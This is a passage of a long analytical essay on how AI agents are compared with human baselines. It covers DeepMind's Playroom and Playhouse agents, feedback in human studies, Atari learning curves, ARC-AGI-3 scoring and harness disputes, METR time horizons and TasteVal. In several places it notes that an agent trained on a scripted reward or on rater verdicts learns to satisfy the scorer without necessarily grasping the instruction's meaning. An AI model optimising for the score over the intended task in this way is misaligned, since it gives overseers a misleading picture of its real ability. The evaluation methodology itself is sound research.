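Developers can also use test scores to guide bigger decisions. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* describes scripted tasks and live sessions with people as central to improving the agent, because the training objective poorly predicted how well an agent would do. Like the earlier agent, this one was trained without any scripted reward. But if developers keep only the changes that raise a score, some information about the scoring rules still enters the design.

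Success can also influence training through the choice of examples. In a simpler experiment in the Playroom, the Interactive Agents Group trained agents to put an object on the bed, using 40,498 human episodes selected because the person had succeeded. None of these agents received reward from the scoring program, but the selection still gave them information about success. A careful report would therefore mention how both the demonstrations and the agents were selected.

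### Agents trained on the scripted reward

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, tests what happens when the scoring program does provide the reward, but it is mainly about rewards based on human judgement. The team first trained an agent to imitate people in the Playhouse, the larger successor to the Playroom. It then asked raters to watch recorded sessions and mark the moments when the player moved closer to the goal or further from it. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and picking up something else earned a negative one. The raters made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

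From these marks the team trained a second network to estimate how well an episode was going. If U(xₜ) is its estimate after everything that has happened up to time t, the agent's reward for the next step is

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

The rewards over an episode add up to the difference between the final estimate and the first. The agent gains reward by picking up the right duck but loses the same amount if that progress is later undone. No one has to define "near" in metres, because the network learns from cases people have judged.

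The team continued to train the imitating agent with this reward. Its success rate on the scripted positioning task roughly doubled, although training again did not use the scripted scores. In live sessions, people judged the agent successful 89% of the time, which was 93% of the rate for people in the same role. This implies a human success rate of about 96%, well above the 65% to 93% that people scored on the scripted tasks in the Playroom. The tasks and rooms were different, but the contrast fits the idea that the scripted rules counted attempts as failures when people would have accepted them.

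For comparison, the team trained another agent with reward from the six scripted tasks, and it did well on them. The team also tested it on 162 situations from earlier sessions, such as requests to build a tower from tissue rolls or put chairs in a row. Each agent continued every situation ten times, and people judged the results. The agent trained on scripted reward scored poorly, and it also struggled in live sessions with people.

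The team thinks this agent did badly because it could not cope with the variety of human requests. That is plausible, since it had practised six kinds of instruction and the test included many more. The test was also deliberately hard, because the situations came from sessions in which people had tried to think of requests that would defeat the agent. But the two kinds of training differed both in who judged success and in the range of situations practised, so an agent trained on human judgements of the same six tasks might have done badly too. Training one would show how much of the failure was due to the scoring rules and how much to the narrow range of tasks.

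An agent that scores high on a scripted task after training on its reward has learned to satisfy the scoring rule, but not necessarily what people mean by the instruction. An untrained person understands the ordinary meaning but doesn't know the rule. If the two get the same score, they may still have very different abilities.

Human judgement can also give an agent an advantage over people. The team trained an agent to build towers, using 55,000 episodes in which people had asked for one, then collected another 66,000 with the improved agent and trained again. After this second round, the agent scored higher than people on a tower-building test judged by raters. It had learned from many verdicts on towers, while the people had no comparable coaching. The result shows that the agent had become very good at satisfying raters, but people might have done better if they had also practised with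 raters' verdicts.

### Testing people both ways

The strongest reason to withhold feedback is that it gives people the same test as the agent. If a person learns from each result while the agent's policy stays fixed, later episodes compare a performer who is still learning with one who has stopped. Withholding feedback also means that each score reflects how the person first understood the instruction, which makes it the right baseline for measuring how well an agent understands ordinary requests.

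Feedback can teach people to exploit the scoring rule. In the positioning task, a player might discover that carrying the ball past the bed is enough to end the episode with a success. Their score would rise, but it would be a worse measure of whether they can follow instructions, and so a worse human standard for judging the agent.

A score earned without feedback may be a poor measure of what people are able to do. Someone who keeps making the same mistake because nobody points it out will look less capable than they are. In ordinary work, a colleague who wanted the ball closer to the bed would say so. And when an agent has trained on the scoring rule, withholding the rule from people preserves the agent's advantage instead of putting the two on equal terms.

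The two baselines are useful for different questions, so researchers should measure both where they can. The simplest way is to use separate groups. *Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays* used separate groups in two experiments. The later experiment kept nearly the same displays and procedure but added the messages "Correct!" and "Wrong!" and tested 30 students who had not taken part before. Randomly assigning people to groups within a single experiment would be better still, because the groups would be less likely to differ in other ways.

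*The Impact of Feedback on the Different Time Courses* used a more informative design to study how people judge whether a sight and a sound occur together. Everyone began with a block of trials without feedback. In the second block, one group received no feedback, one received feedback that was always correct, and two others received feedback that was correct in 80% or 50% of trials. Nobody received feedback in the third block.

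This design would suit the positioning task well. The first block would provide a clean baseline. In the second, the group with accurate feedback could learn the rule. The group whose messages were right only half the time could not, although the messages might still keep them alert. A difference between these groups would suggest that information about the rule caused it. If the improvement lasted into the third block, people had probably learned something, but if it vanished, that would suggest they had only been trying harder. Random messages could also frustrate people, so the group without feedback is needed for comparison.

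Another group could get the one-metre limit in its instructions but no feedback. If the group with accurate feedback did better, its advantage would have to come from something other than knowing the rule, such as practice at judging distances on the screen or greater effort.

A fairly small experiment could detect a useful difference. With 250 independent episodes per group, a rise from 65% to 80% would be almost four times its standard error of 3.9 points. Episodes by the same person are not fully independent, so the real experiment would need more than 250 per group.

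Researchers who can run only one group can still ask players how well they think they did. In *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, which tested how well people see small misalignments between lines, participants estimated after every eight trials how many they had got right. A Playroom player could answer a similar question after each episode without being told the program's result. If the player reports success and the program records a failure, the player's idea of success probably differs from the program's criterion. If the player admits that the ball never reached the bed, the problem was the controls, the time limit or a lapse of attention.

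If both human baselines are available, the main comparison should use the one that matches the agent's training. An agent that only imitated people should be compared with people who received no feedback. An agent that learned from the scoring program should be compared with people who had a chance to learn the scoring rule, and the score without feedback should also be reported to show how much the rule differs from the instruction.

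## Practice, prior knowledge and the speed of learning

People and agents both improve with practice, so a comparison between them depends on how long each has practiced. Researchers can compare how well each performs once further practice brings little improvement, or how quickly each reaches that point. An agent can do better than people on one of these measures and worse on the other.

First-contact performance is how well a person or agent does on a task that is new to them. A learning curve shows how performance changes with experience, measured in hours, episodes or actions. A person or agent with high sample efficiency needs little experience to reach a given score.

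Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's score after n hours of practice is 80 − 40e^(−n/2) and an agent's is 95(1 − e^(−n/200)). The person starts at 40 points and levels off at 80, while the agent starts at zero, levels off at 95 and takes a hundred times as long to approach its limit.

| Hours of practice | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 65 | 1 |
| 10 | 80 | 5 |
| 100 | 80 | 37 |
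| 369 | 80 | 80 |
| 912 | 80 | 94 |

The person's and the agent's learning curves cross at about 369 hours of practice, so the person scores higher in any comparison made before then and the agent in any made after. Which of them is more sample-efficient also depends on the target score. The person reaches 60 points in about 1.4 hours and the agent in 200, but only the agent reaches 90, after 589 hours. After 912 hours of practice, the agent leads by 14 points if the person has practised for as long, and by 29 if the person stopped after two hours.

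### Two hours against 38 days

The 2015 Atari comparison was uneven in this way. The tester practised each game for two hours, while Mnih and colleagues trained DQN for the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play, some 450 times as long. The comparison was therefore between DQN after very long training and a tester who was probably still improving. The world records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected show how much further people can get.

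A later version of the test, Atari 100k, gives the agent and the tester nearly equal practice time. The agent gets 100,000 actions per game, each lasting four frames at 60 frames per second, which is about one hour and 50 minutes of play. With that much practice, DreamerV3 beat the tester in only one of the first eight games in alphabetical order.

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues recorded how people's scores rise as they play. People learned to play several games well within minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. People who had first read a game's manual or watched someone else play did better at the start. Neither reading nor watching counts as practice if researchers measure only time at the controls.

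### What people know before they start

Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much of this speed comes from prior knowledge in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes and a key, which people finished in about two minutes. Most players can guess that ladders are for climbing and that spikes hurt. The researchers then redrew the game to remove such cues while leaving its rules unchanged. In some versions they replaced recognisable pictures with plain blocks of colour, and in others they made it hard to tell objects from the background. With the most drastic changes, people needed more than 20 minutes to finish.

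A reinforcement learning agent, which had none of this knowledge, took about as long on most of the altered versions as on the original, though it was far slower than people on all of them. The game had not become more complicated, so people's tenfold slowdown came from being unable to use what they knew. The most valuable knowledge was very general, such as the expectation that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

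### What "equal experience" could mean

The simplest definition of learning speed measures progress from the learner's first attempt at the new task. The person and the agent get the same number of hours or actions, and anything they learned earlier doesn't count towards that limit. This is enough for an employer who wants to know how fast an agent will pick up unfamiliar software. But the learners can still start with very different amounts of experience, since DQN began with random network weights and a 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours.

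There is no common unit for measuring all of that experience. A language model's training data contains more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including descriptions of many games. But the model has never climbed a ladder, and nobody knows how much text about ladders would teach as much as climbing one.

Researchers can instead invent tasks where earlier experience helps no one much. But developers can prepare a model for a whole type of task without seeing the test itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an example from the foundation's earlier coloured-grid puzzles. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as an array of numbers, without naming the test or saying which colours the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It had evidently learned the test's colour code in training, although this doesn't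 show that it had seen that particular puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its human players

ARC-AGI-3 uses 135 small games to measure how players learn a game they have not seen before. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven commands: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, black pieces move together with their mirror images, and the player has to work out that the pieces must cover every yellow target.

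The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed for basic expectations about objects, geometry, physics and things that pursue goals. People therefore lose many of the cues that Dubey's team removed, but keep the general knowledge that mattered most. The designers also tested whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

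The designers limited random play to one success in 10,000 tries at a level, so its baseline score is close to zero. Introductory levels can be easier. For example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

The human study, held at a testing centre in San Francisco, involved 486 members of the public, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants. Ten people were supposed to try each game, but the attempts average only about seven per game. Part of this shortfall may be because an attempt counted only if it had more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes.

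Participants got one attempt at each game and could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. They knew which commands were available and saw the same short prompt as the models. The prompt states that the goal is to win but does not explain how. Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they solved. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game, and the attempt ended after 30.

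The human players tried about nine games per session on average, so the format was new to them only in the first game. By the ninth, a player had probably learned to expect an easy opening level and rules that build on each other. An agent that begins every game with an empty memory does not get this practice.

### Squared efficiency and a misplaced cap

The human baseline for a level is the upper-median action count among the people who completed it. If four or five people complete a level, the baseline is the third-lowest count. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this after finding that one lucky early choice could make that count very hard to match.

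If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a, the basic level score is

(h/a)²

An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Without the square, it would score 10%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%.

In practice, the agent in the first example would score zero on the official leaderboard. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions for a level, so this one would be stopped after about 50. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about 4%.

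An agent that beats the baseline can score more than 100% on a level, up to a cap, but descriptions of the cap differ. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, min(1.15, h/a)², limits the ratio before squaring it, which allows a level score of up to 132%. But the text just before the formula gives the maximum as 115%, as does *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, ARC Prize's documentation for the official scorer. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, writes the rule as min(1.15, (h/a)²), which gives the same 115% maximum. The cap almost certainly applies after squaring, and the printed formula is a mistake.

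The difference between the documented rule and the printed formula matters when an agent does well on most levels and badly on one. Each level's weight is its number, and the game score is the weighted average, with a maximum of 100%. Suppose an agent reaches the per-level cap on the first four levels of a five-level game. It can still score 100% for the game if, on the last level, it uses up to 20% more actions than the baseline under the documented rule, or up to 68% more under the printed formula.

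The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, an agent that completes only the first four gets at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it was.

### What people would score

The researchers rank only the people who completed a level when setting its baseline, so those who gave up do not affect it. People solved every level of the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who played r11l solved it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did.

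In sp80, two of 12 players completed all six levels. The players in the middle of the ranking completed only two levels, and even perfect play on those would have given them a score of 3/21, or 14%. An agent that scored 50% on this game would therefore have done much better than most of the people who tried it.

The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 have stricter baselines, relative to everyone who started, because mostly stronger players get far enough to set them. These levels also have the largest weights. The score can show whether an agent learns as efficiently as people who succeed, but it does not compare the agent with an average attempt.

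### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the official leaderboard, with 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In a six-level game, an agent that completes only the first level, but does so as efficiently as the baseline, earns 1/21, or 4.8%. It could score 0.5% overall by doing that in about one game in ten and failing everything else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%.

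Scores rose quickly from July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, ARC Prize reported two very different scores for the same model for the first time. GPT-6 Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

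| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Both scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results that the foundation published in December. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives a slightly lower standard score for Fable 5.2, 79%. ARC Prize's results page doesn't specify the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but its figures for the other three models match their adapter scores.

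With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected agents to remain less efficient, solving games only after much more exploration than people.

These results come from the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps as hidden from developers as it can when testing runs through an outside company's servers. The games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them, so memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation. Models could still have been trained on large numbers of similar games, which ARC Prize believes happened, by accident or design, with its two earlier tests. A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games has a similar advantage, but developers can give a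 model far more of this practice.

### Whether a harness is preparation

The dispute over harnesses began in late July with OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. The two settings preserved GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair. Since GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has reported results from both setups.

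For a comparison with people, OpenAI had the better argument. A person who presses a key still remembers why they pressed it, so a harness that discards the model's reasons for its actions imposes a handicap that no human participant had. Preserving those reasons gives the model no information about the games. The standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies under one set of rules.

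But neither harness matches the human conditions exactly. ARC Prize points out that the participants had no scratch pad or programming tools. A model's written notes are a kind of scratch pad, even in the standard harness.

Some harnesses provide much more than memory. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, added one aid after another to GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
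| Official harness, with each frame as text | 13.3% |
| Images instead of text | 47.3% |
| More actions and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation | 65.8% |
| Notes, with advice to build a revisable model of the game | 70.1% |
| A stored copy of every past frame, which the model can inspect | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.0% |

People also saw pictures and remembered the game as they played, so the steps up to 65.8% mostly gave agents what people already had. The exception is the extra actions and time, which added only about four points. The other 33 points came from written notes, advice, perfect records and exact measurements. The size of each step may depend on the order the researchers added the aids in. For example, with the full harness in place, going back to text made little difference to the score.

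The large gain from images is nevertheless evidence against the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that the format of the frames does not limit the models. The paper bases this claim on an experiment in which a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1% with the same frame format. This shows that a model with a good strategy can do well despite the format, but the format may still make the game harder.

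The same experiment is the foundation's main evidence that specially built harnesses don't carry over to new games. On BP35, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the Duke harness. But the harness worked extremely well on TR87, and neither game was among the three the researchers had targeted when they built it. This suggests that the harness contained some useful general strategy.

A harness counts as preparation if its designers have put knowledge of the games into it. A person who has heard from an expert that later levels combine earlier rules is no longer a first-time player, and neither is a model with that advice in its prompt. General memory and vision tools are different because they can also help with unrelated tasks. Han and colleagues used VISTA with minimal changes on 34 browser games from another test, where GPT-5.6 Sol did better than novice human players. Designers can make a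 stronger case that their harness is general if they finalize it before they see any of the test's games.

### Thinking that the score does not count

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that can change the game. An agent can reason for hours, write programs and simulate thousands of moves before acting, and none of this lowers its score. Banwait calls this "zero-cost internal computation" and notes that the scoring rule favours elaborate planning over trial and error.

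*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes full use of this rule. The model writes a program that reproduces what it has seen of the game, checks the program against every move so far and uses it to search for a solution. On the fifth level of ls20, Claude Opus 4.8 used 65 actions with this search and 233 without it. Claude Fable 5 completed the 25 public games with 57% as many actions as the human baseline. People can also plan ahead mentally, but they can't work through thousands of positions without an error.

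More reasoning can raise the score even when the harness stays the same. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested four versions of an agent on the public games. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort increased the simplest version's score from 58.9% to 72.5%. The median run across the study took 4 hours and 26 minutes, about 36 times as long as the median human attempt in ARC-AGI-3's study, which took 7.4 minutes. The human figure includes attempts that people abandoned.

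The pattern is different for GPT-6 Astra. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. Keeping its earlier thoughts evidently helped the model more than additional reasoning did. The 99.9% run still took a lot of computation, costing about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

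Counting actions is still useful because it shows how much evidence a learner needed from the world, which is what sample efficiency means. Outside games, an experiment may damage a machine or waste a week, while computation only costs money. An agent also can't search for a solution in its own simulation until it has worked out the rules from real moves. If it works them out with half as many actions as people, it has probably learned more from each action, or at least wasted fewer.

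People and agents have different reasons to limit their actions. The participants earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer moves, and their time was limited. Pressing a few keys to see what happened was a sensible way to save time and mental effort. Their action counts therefore reflect how they chose to learn as well as how well they could learn. OpenAI notes that the models don't know how they will be scored either, but a model has less reason to hurry.

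A low action count can also come from better play rather than faster learning. *ARC-AGI-3* partly separates these by estimating the fewest moves that a player who already understands a level would need. The gap between that number and the best human first attempt is roughly the number of moves spent exploring. Suppose a level needs 20 moves, the human baseline is 50 and an agent takes 25. It's unclear from these totals how many of the person's 30 extra moves went into finding the rules and how many into clumsy solutions. Having people replay each level after solving it would help, because most of the extra moves on the second attempt would come from clumsy play.

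Researchers could test how much the incentives matter by recruiting a second group, giving them unlimited time and paper for notes, and paying them for every action they save. If the median player then needed half as many actions, GPT-6 Astra's lead of 52% would almost disappear. If the number of actions barely changed, the original baseline would be a fair measure of how much experience people need, and it would be much harder to dispute that the agent learns more from each action.

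## Which people, how motivated and how many

The human score on a task depends on which people researchers measure, usually a small group, and on what reasons those people have to try hard or give up. For example, ARC-AGI-3's human baseline might change if researchers paid participants for efficiency or recruited different people.

### Novices, typical workers, experts and record holders

The right group depends on the purpose of the comparison. Novices show how far someone gets without training, so they suit a claim that an agent picks up unfamiliar software as well as a newcomer does. An employer considering an agent for some work needs to know the typical performance of people who already do that job. Experts are the right group for testing whether an agent could stand in for a scarce specialist. The best performance on record shows only whether an agent has done something that no person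 has done. The choice can greatly change the result. In the Atari games, the same agent had a median score of about 200% on a scale based on the games tester's performance and 4% on one based on world records.

Expertise also depends on familiarity with the particular project. A programmer with ten years' experience is still a newcomer to a program she has never seen. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

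### How METR recruited and paid its contractors

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. METR paid bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than other contractors.

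Most of the longer tasks came from a collection called HCAST. The researchers kept 286 successes from about 460 attempts. The rest included failures, attempts at tasks outside the study, and attempts that broke the rules, for instance by using forbidden AI tools. The paper's other total, 558 attempts, also covers the research tasks in RE-Bench. On those tasks, contractors tried to score as high as they could and were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the human scores.

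METR staff also watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at ten minutes may therefore involve only a few minutes of actual work.

### What dropping the failures does to the ratings

METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so its task ratings tend to be too short. Suppose four contractors would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to finish a task. The geometric mean of all four times is 5.7 hours. If everyone has to stop after eight hours, the slowest person never finishes, and the mean of the other three is 4 hours. If the person who would need eight hours also gives up early, the rating falls to 2.8 hours. This is half the mean for all four, so an agent that completes the task gets half the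 credit it should.

The effect is largest for long tasks, where contractors often succeeded less than half the time.

Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures anyway, for two reasons. Measuring how people's chances of success rise with time would have taken many more attempts at each task. And many of the failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to an agent, such as boredom, interruptions or a contractor's lack of the right expertise. The second reason justifies dropping only those failures. If people failed because a task required a lucky guess, an agent would face the same obstacle, so those failures are evidence of how hard the task is.

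### Why professionals had a horizon of 1.5 hours

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for the agents. They expected about eight hours, because METR paid for up to eight hours on each task. If half of all people finish a task within its typical time, people with eight hours should succeed at half of the eight-hour tasks. The contractors' horizon was only about 1.5 hours. Taken literally, this result would mean OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals.

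The researchers consider the figure artificially low, largely because of how contractors were paid. A contractor who is stuck might see a 20% chance of earning the bonus after six more hours, while another task offers an 80% chance after two hours. If the bonuses are equal, staying is worth 0.2/6, or about 3% of a bonus per hour, and leaving is worth 0.8/2, or 40%. The sensible choice is to submit a quick guess and move on, which an employee who has to deliver the project can't do. METR records the guess as a failure.

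Some critics would use the human success rates despite this problem. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing models with people's actual reliability is a better guide to human-level ability than a fixed 50% target, which people themselves miss on long tasks. One can then look for the task length at which an agent and people succeed equally often. If both success rates follow METR's formula, the curves cross at

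ln t = (βₐ ln hₐ − βₚ ln hₚ) / (βₐ − βₚ)

where h is the horizon, β is the slope, and the subscripts stand for the agent and people. The difficulty is that the denominator is close to zero when the slopes are similar. Suppose people have a horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.50, and an agent has a horizon of 300 minutes. With a slope of 0.60, the agent's curve meets the human one at about 2,060 hours. With a slope of 0.55, it does so at 97 years.

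Real results are just as unstable. The horizon in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is about 845,000 years. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would drop to 35.9 minutes. The post's author replied that the estimated date of human-level performance would move much less, from early to late 2026. But a horizon that can change this much with people's motivation is not a usable measure of the agent.

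### Contractors and maintainers

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on problems that the maintainers had already solved as part of their normal work. Maintainers also reviewed the solutions, giving 1 to work they could accept as it was, 0.75 to work with trivial flaws, and 0.25 to work that needed small changes first.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio |
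|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 6 |
| One half of a two-part problem | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 |

The low end of the range comes from a contractor whose solution the reviewer could not yet accept. If METR had counted only acceptable work, the range would have been about 14 to 19 times. Neither range is precise, because there are only four pairs of times and one problem was slightly altered. But even the smallest ratio is larger than most of the differences between ways of averaging human times.

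The contractors often did not know the tools and methods used in the program. The AI agents knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. People and agents who are new to a project can therefore lack different knowledge.

Even when researchers only estimate how long a task would take a person, they have to choose what kind of person they mean. SWE-bench Verified, a test made from problems in public software projects, uses estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had contractors attempt four tasks estimated at less than 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimate.

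If estimates of how long people take are too low mainly for easy tasks, weaker models' horizons will be too short, and later models will seem to have improved faster than they did. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the low estimates for easy tasks may explain part of this difference.

### METR's later changes

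In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and revised the human times of 26 existing ones. The expanded collection has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14. Five of these have measured human times, down from six, and the other 26 have estimated times.

Most of the human times in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues are estimates too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. The human standard for that task is the judgement of specialists at one organisation rather than the time a contractor needs.

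The remaining biases have opposite effects. METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in ordinary work, because the contractors had so little context. Excluding failed attempts makes the times shorter. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, especially since the error from excluding failures grows with task length.

### The best of several experts

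In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used the best human attempt at each task as their baseline. The test has eight AI research problems on topics such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The participant designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Every participant works with the same coding agent, so scores depend much less on programming skill.

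The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They assigned at least two experts to each task, with an average of three. Before starting, the experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. People and models were both limited to 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip and 120 hours overall.

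A model's main score is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the score is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final results, measured from a simple starting solution, were only 1.14 times as good as the best expert's, so its advantage was mostly that it needed less computing time. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

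A baseline set by the best score among several people gets harder to beat as researchers recruit more people, whereas an average only gets more precise. The table shows the expected effect if people's scores follow a bell curve.

| People per task | Expected percentile of the best | Expected lead over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 0 standard deviations |
| 2 | 67th | 0.56 |
| 3 | 75th | 0.85 |
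| 10 | 91st | 1.54 |
| 24 | 96th | 1.95 |

An agent exactly as good as the experts would beat the best of three experts in only a quarter of comparisons, because each of the four is equally likely to come first. TasteVal compares the best expert with a model's average over six runs, so it probably understates the model's lead over a typical expert. But the best of three is also far from the best in the profession, and the baseline would have been considerably stronger if all 24 experts had attempted every task.

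For the same reason, researchers should not compare a best-of-two score with a best-of-ten score as if both meant "expert level". The mean of two attempts, which AppSci-Bench used, avoids this problem but can still be far from the true average.

TasteVal's experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. Software monitors rejected 5.6 of their proposed experiments per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no computing time, so the rejections probably had little direct effect on the main score, but they did take up the experts' time and attention.

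### How certain is an eight-point gap?

Even with the right people, a human score is only an estimate. On the Playroom's existence question, people scored 80% and the agent 72%, and each standard error was below 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is therefore at most

√(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042

The gap of 0.08 is at least 1.9 standard errors. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, so in the worst case the gap just misses it. The standard error of the agent's score is probably below the upper limit. With 1,000 episodes, it is about 0.014, which would make the gap at least 2.4 standard errors.

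These calculations assume that the standard errors account for who played. Episodes by the same person are usually alike, because a careless player is careless in many rooms. If each of several players completes m episodes, for a total of N, the standard error of their success rate p is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

where ρ is the correlation between two episodes by the same player. With p at 80%, a modest ρ of 0.1 means that individual players' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 13 points. The next table uses these invented values and gives the agent a standard error of 1.4 points.

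| Players | Episodes each | Standard error of the human score | Eight-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 2.5 points | 2.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.0 points | 2.4 |
| 10 | 25 | 4.7 points | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.0 points | 1.9 |

The first three rows all have 250 episodes, but the evidence is much weaker with ten players than with 250. A formula that ignores the players would give the same standard error, 2.5 points, for all three. Having the ten players complete 40 times as many episodes barely helps, because it gives a very precise average for those ten people but little information about anyone else.

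### Tasks are a sample too

The same problem arises with tasks if researchers want to generalize beyond the ones they tested. In the Playroom, people led the agent by 8, 14, 15, 16, 28 and 57 points on the six tasks, an average of 23. For these six tasks alone, the standard error of that average is at most 1.7 points, if the errors are independent. If the six tasks represent simple Playroom instructions in general, the standard error must also include the variation between tasks. The six gaps have a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the standard error is 18/√6, or about 7.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 42 points. Even this interval is optimistic, because the designers did not pick the tasks at random.

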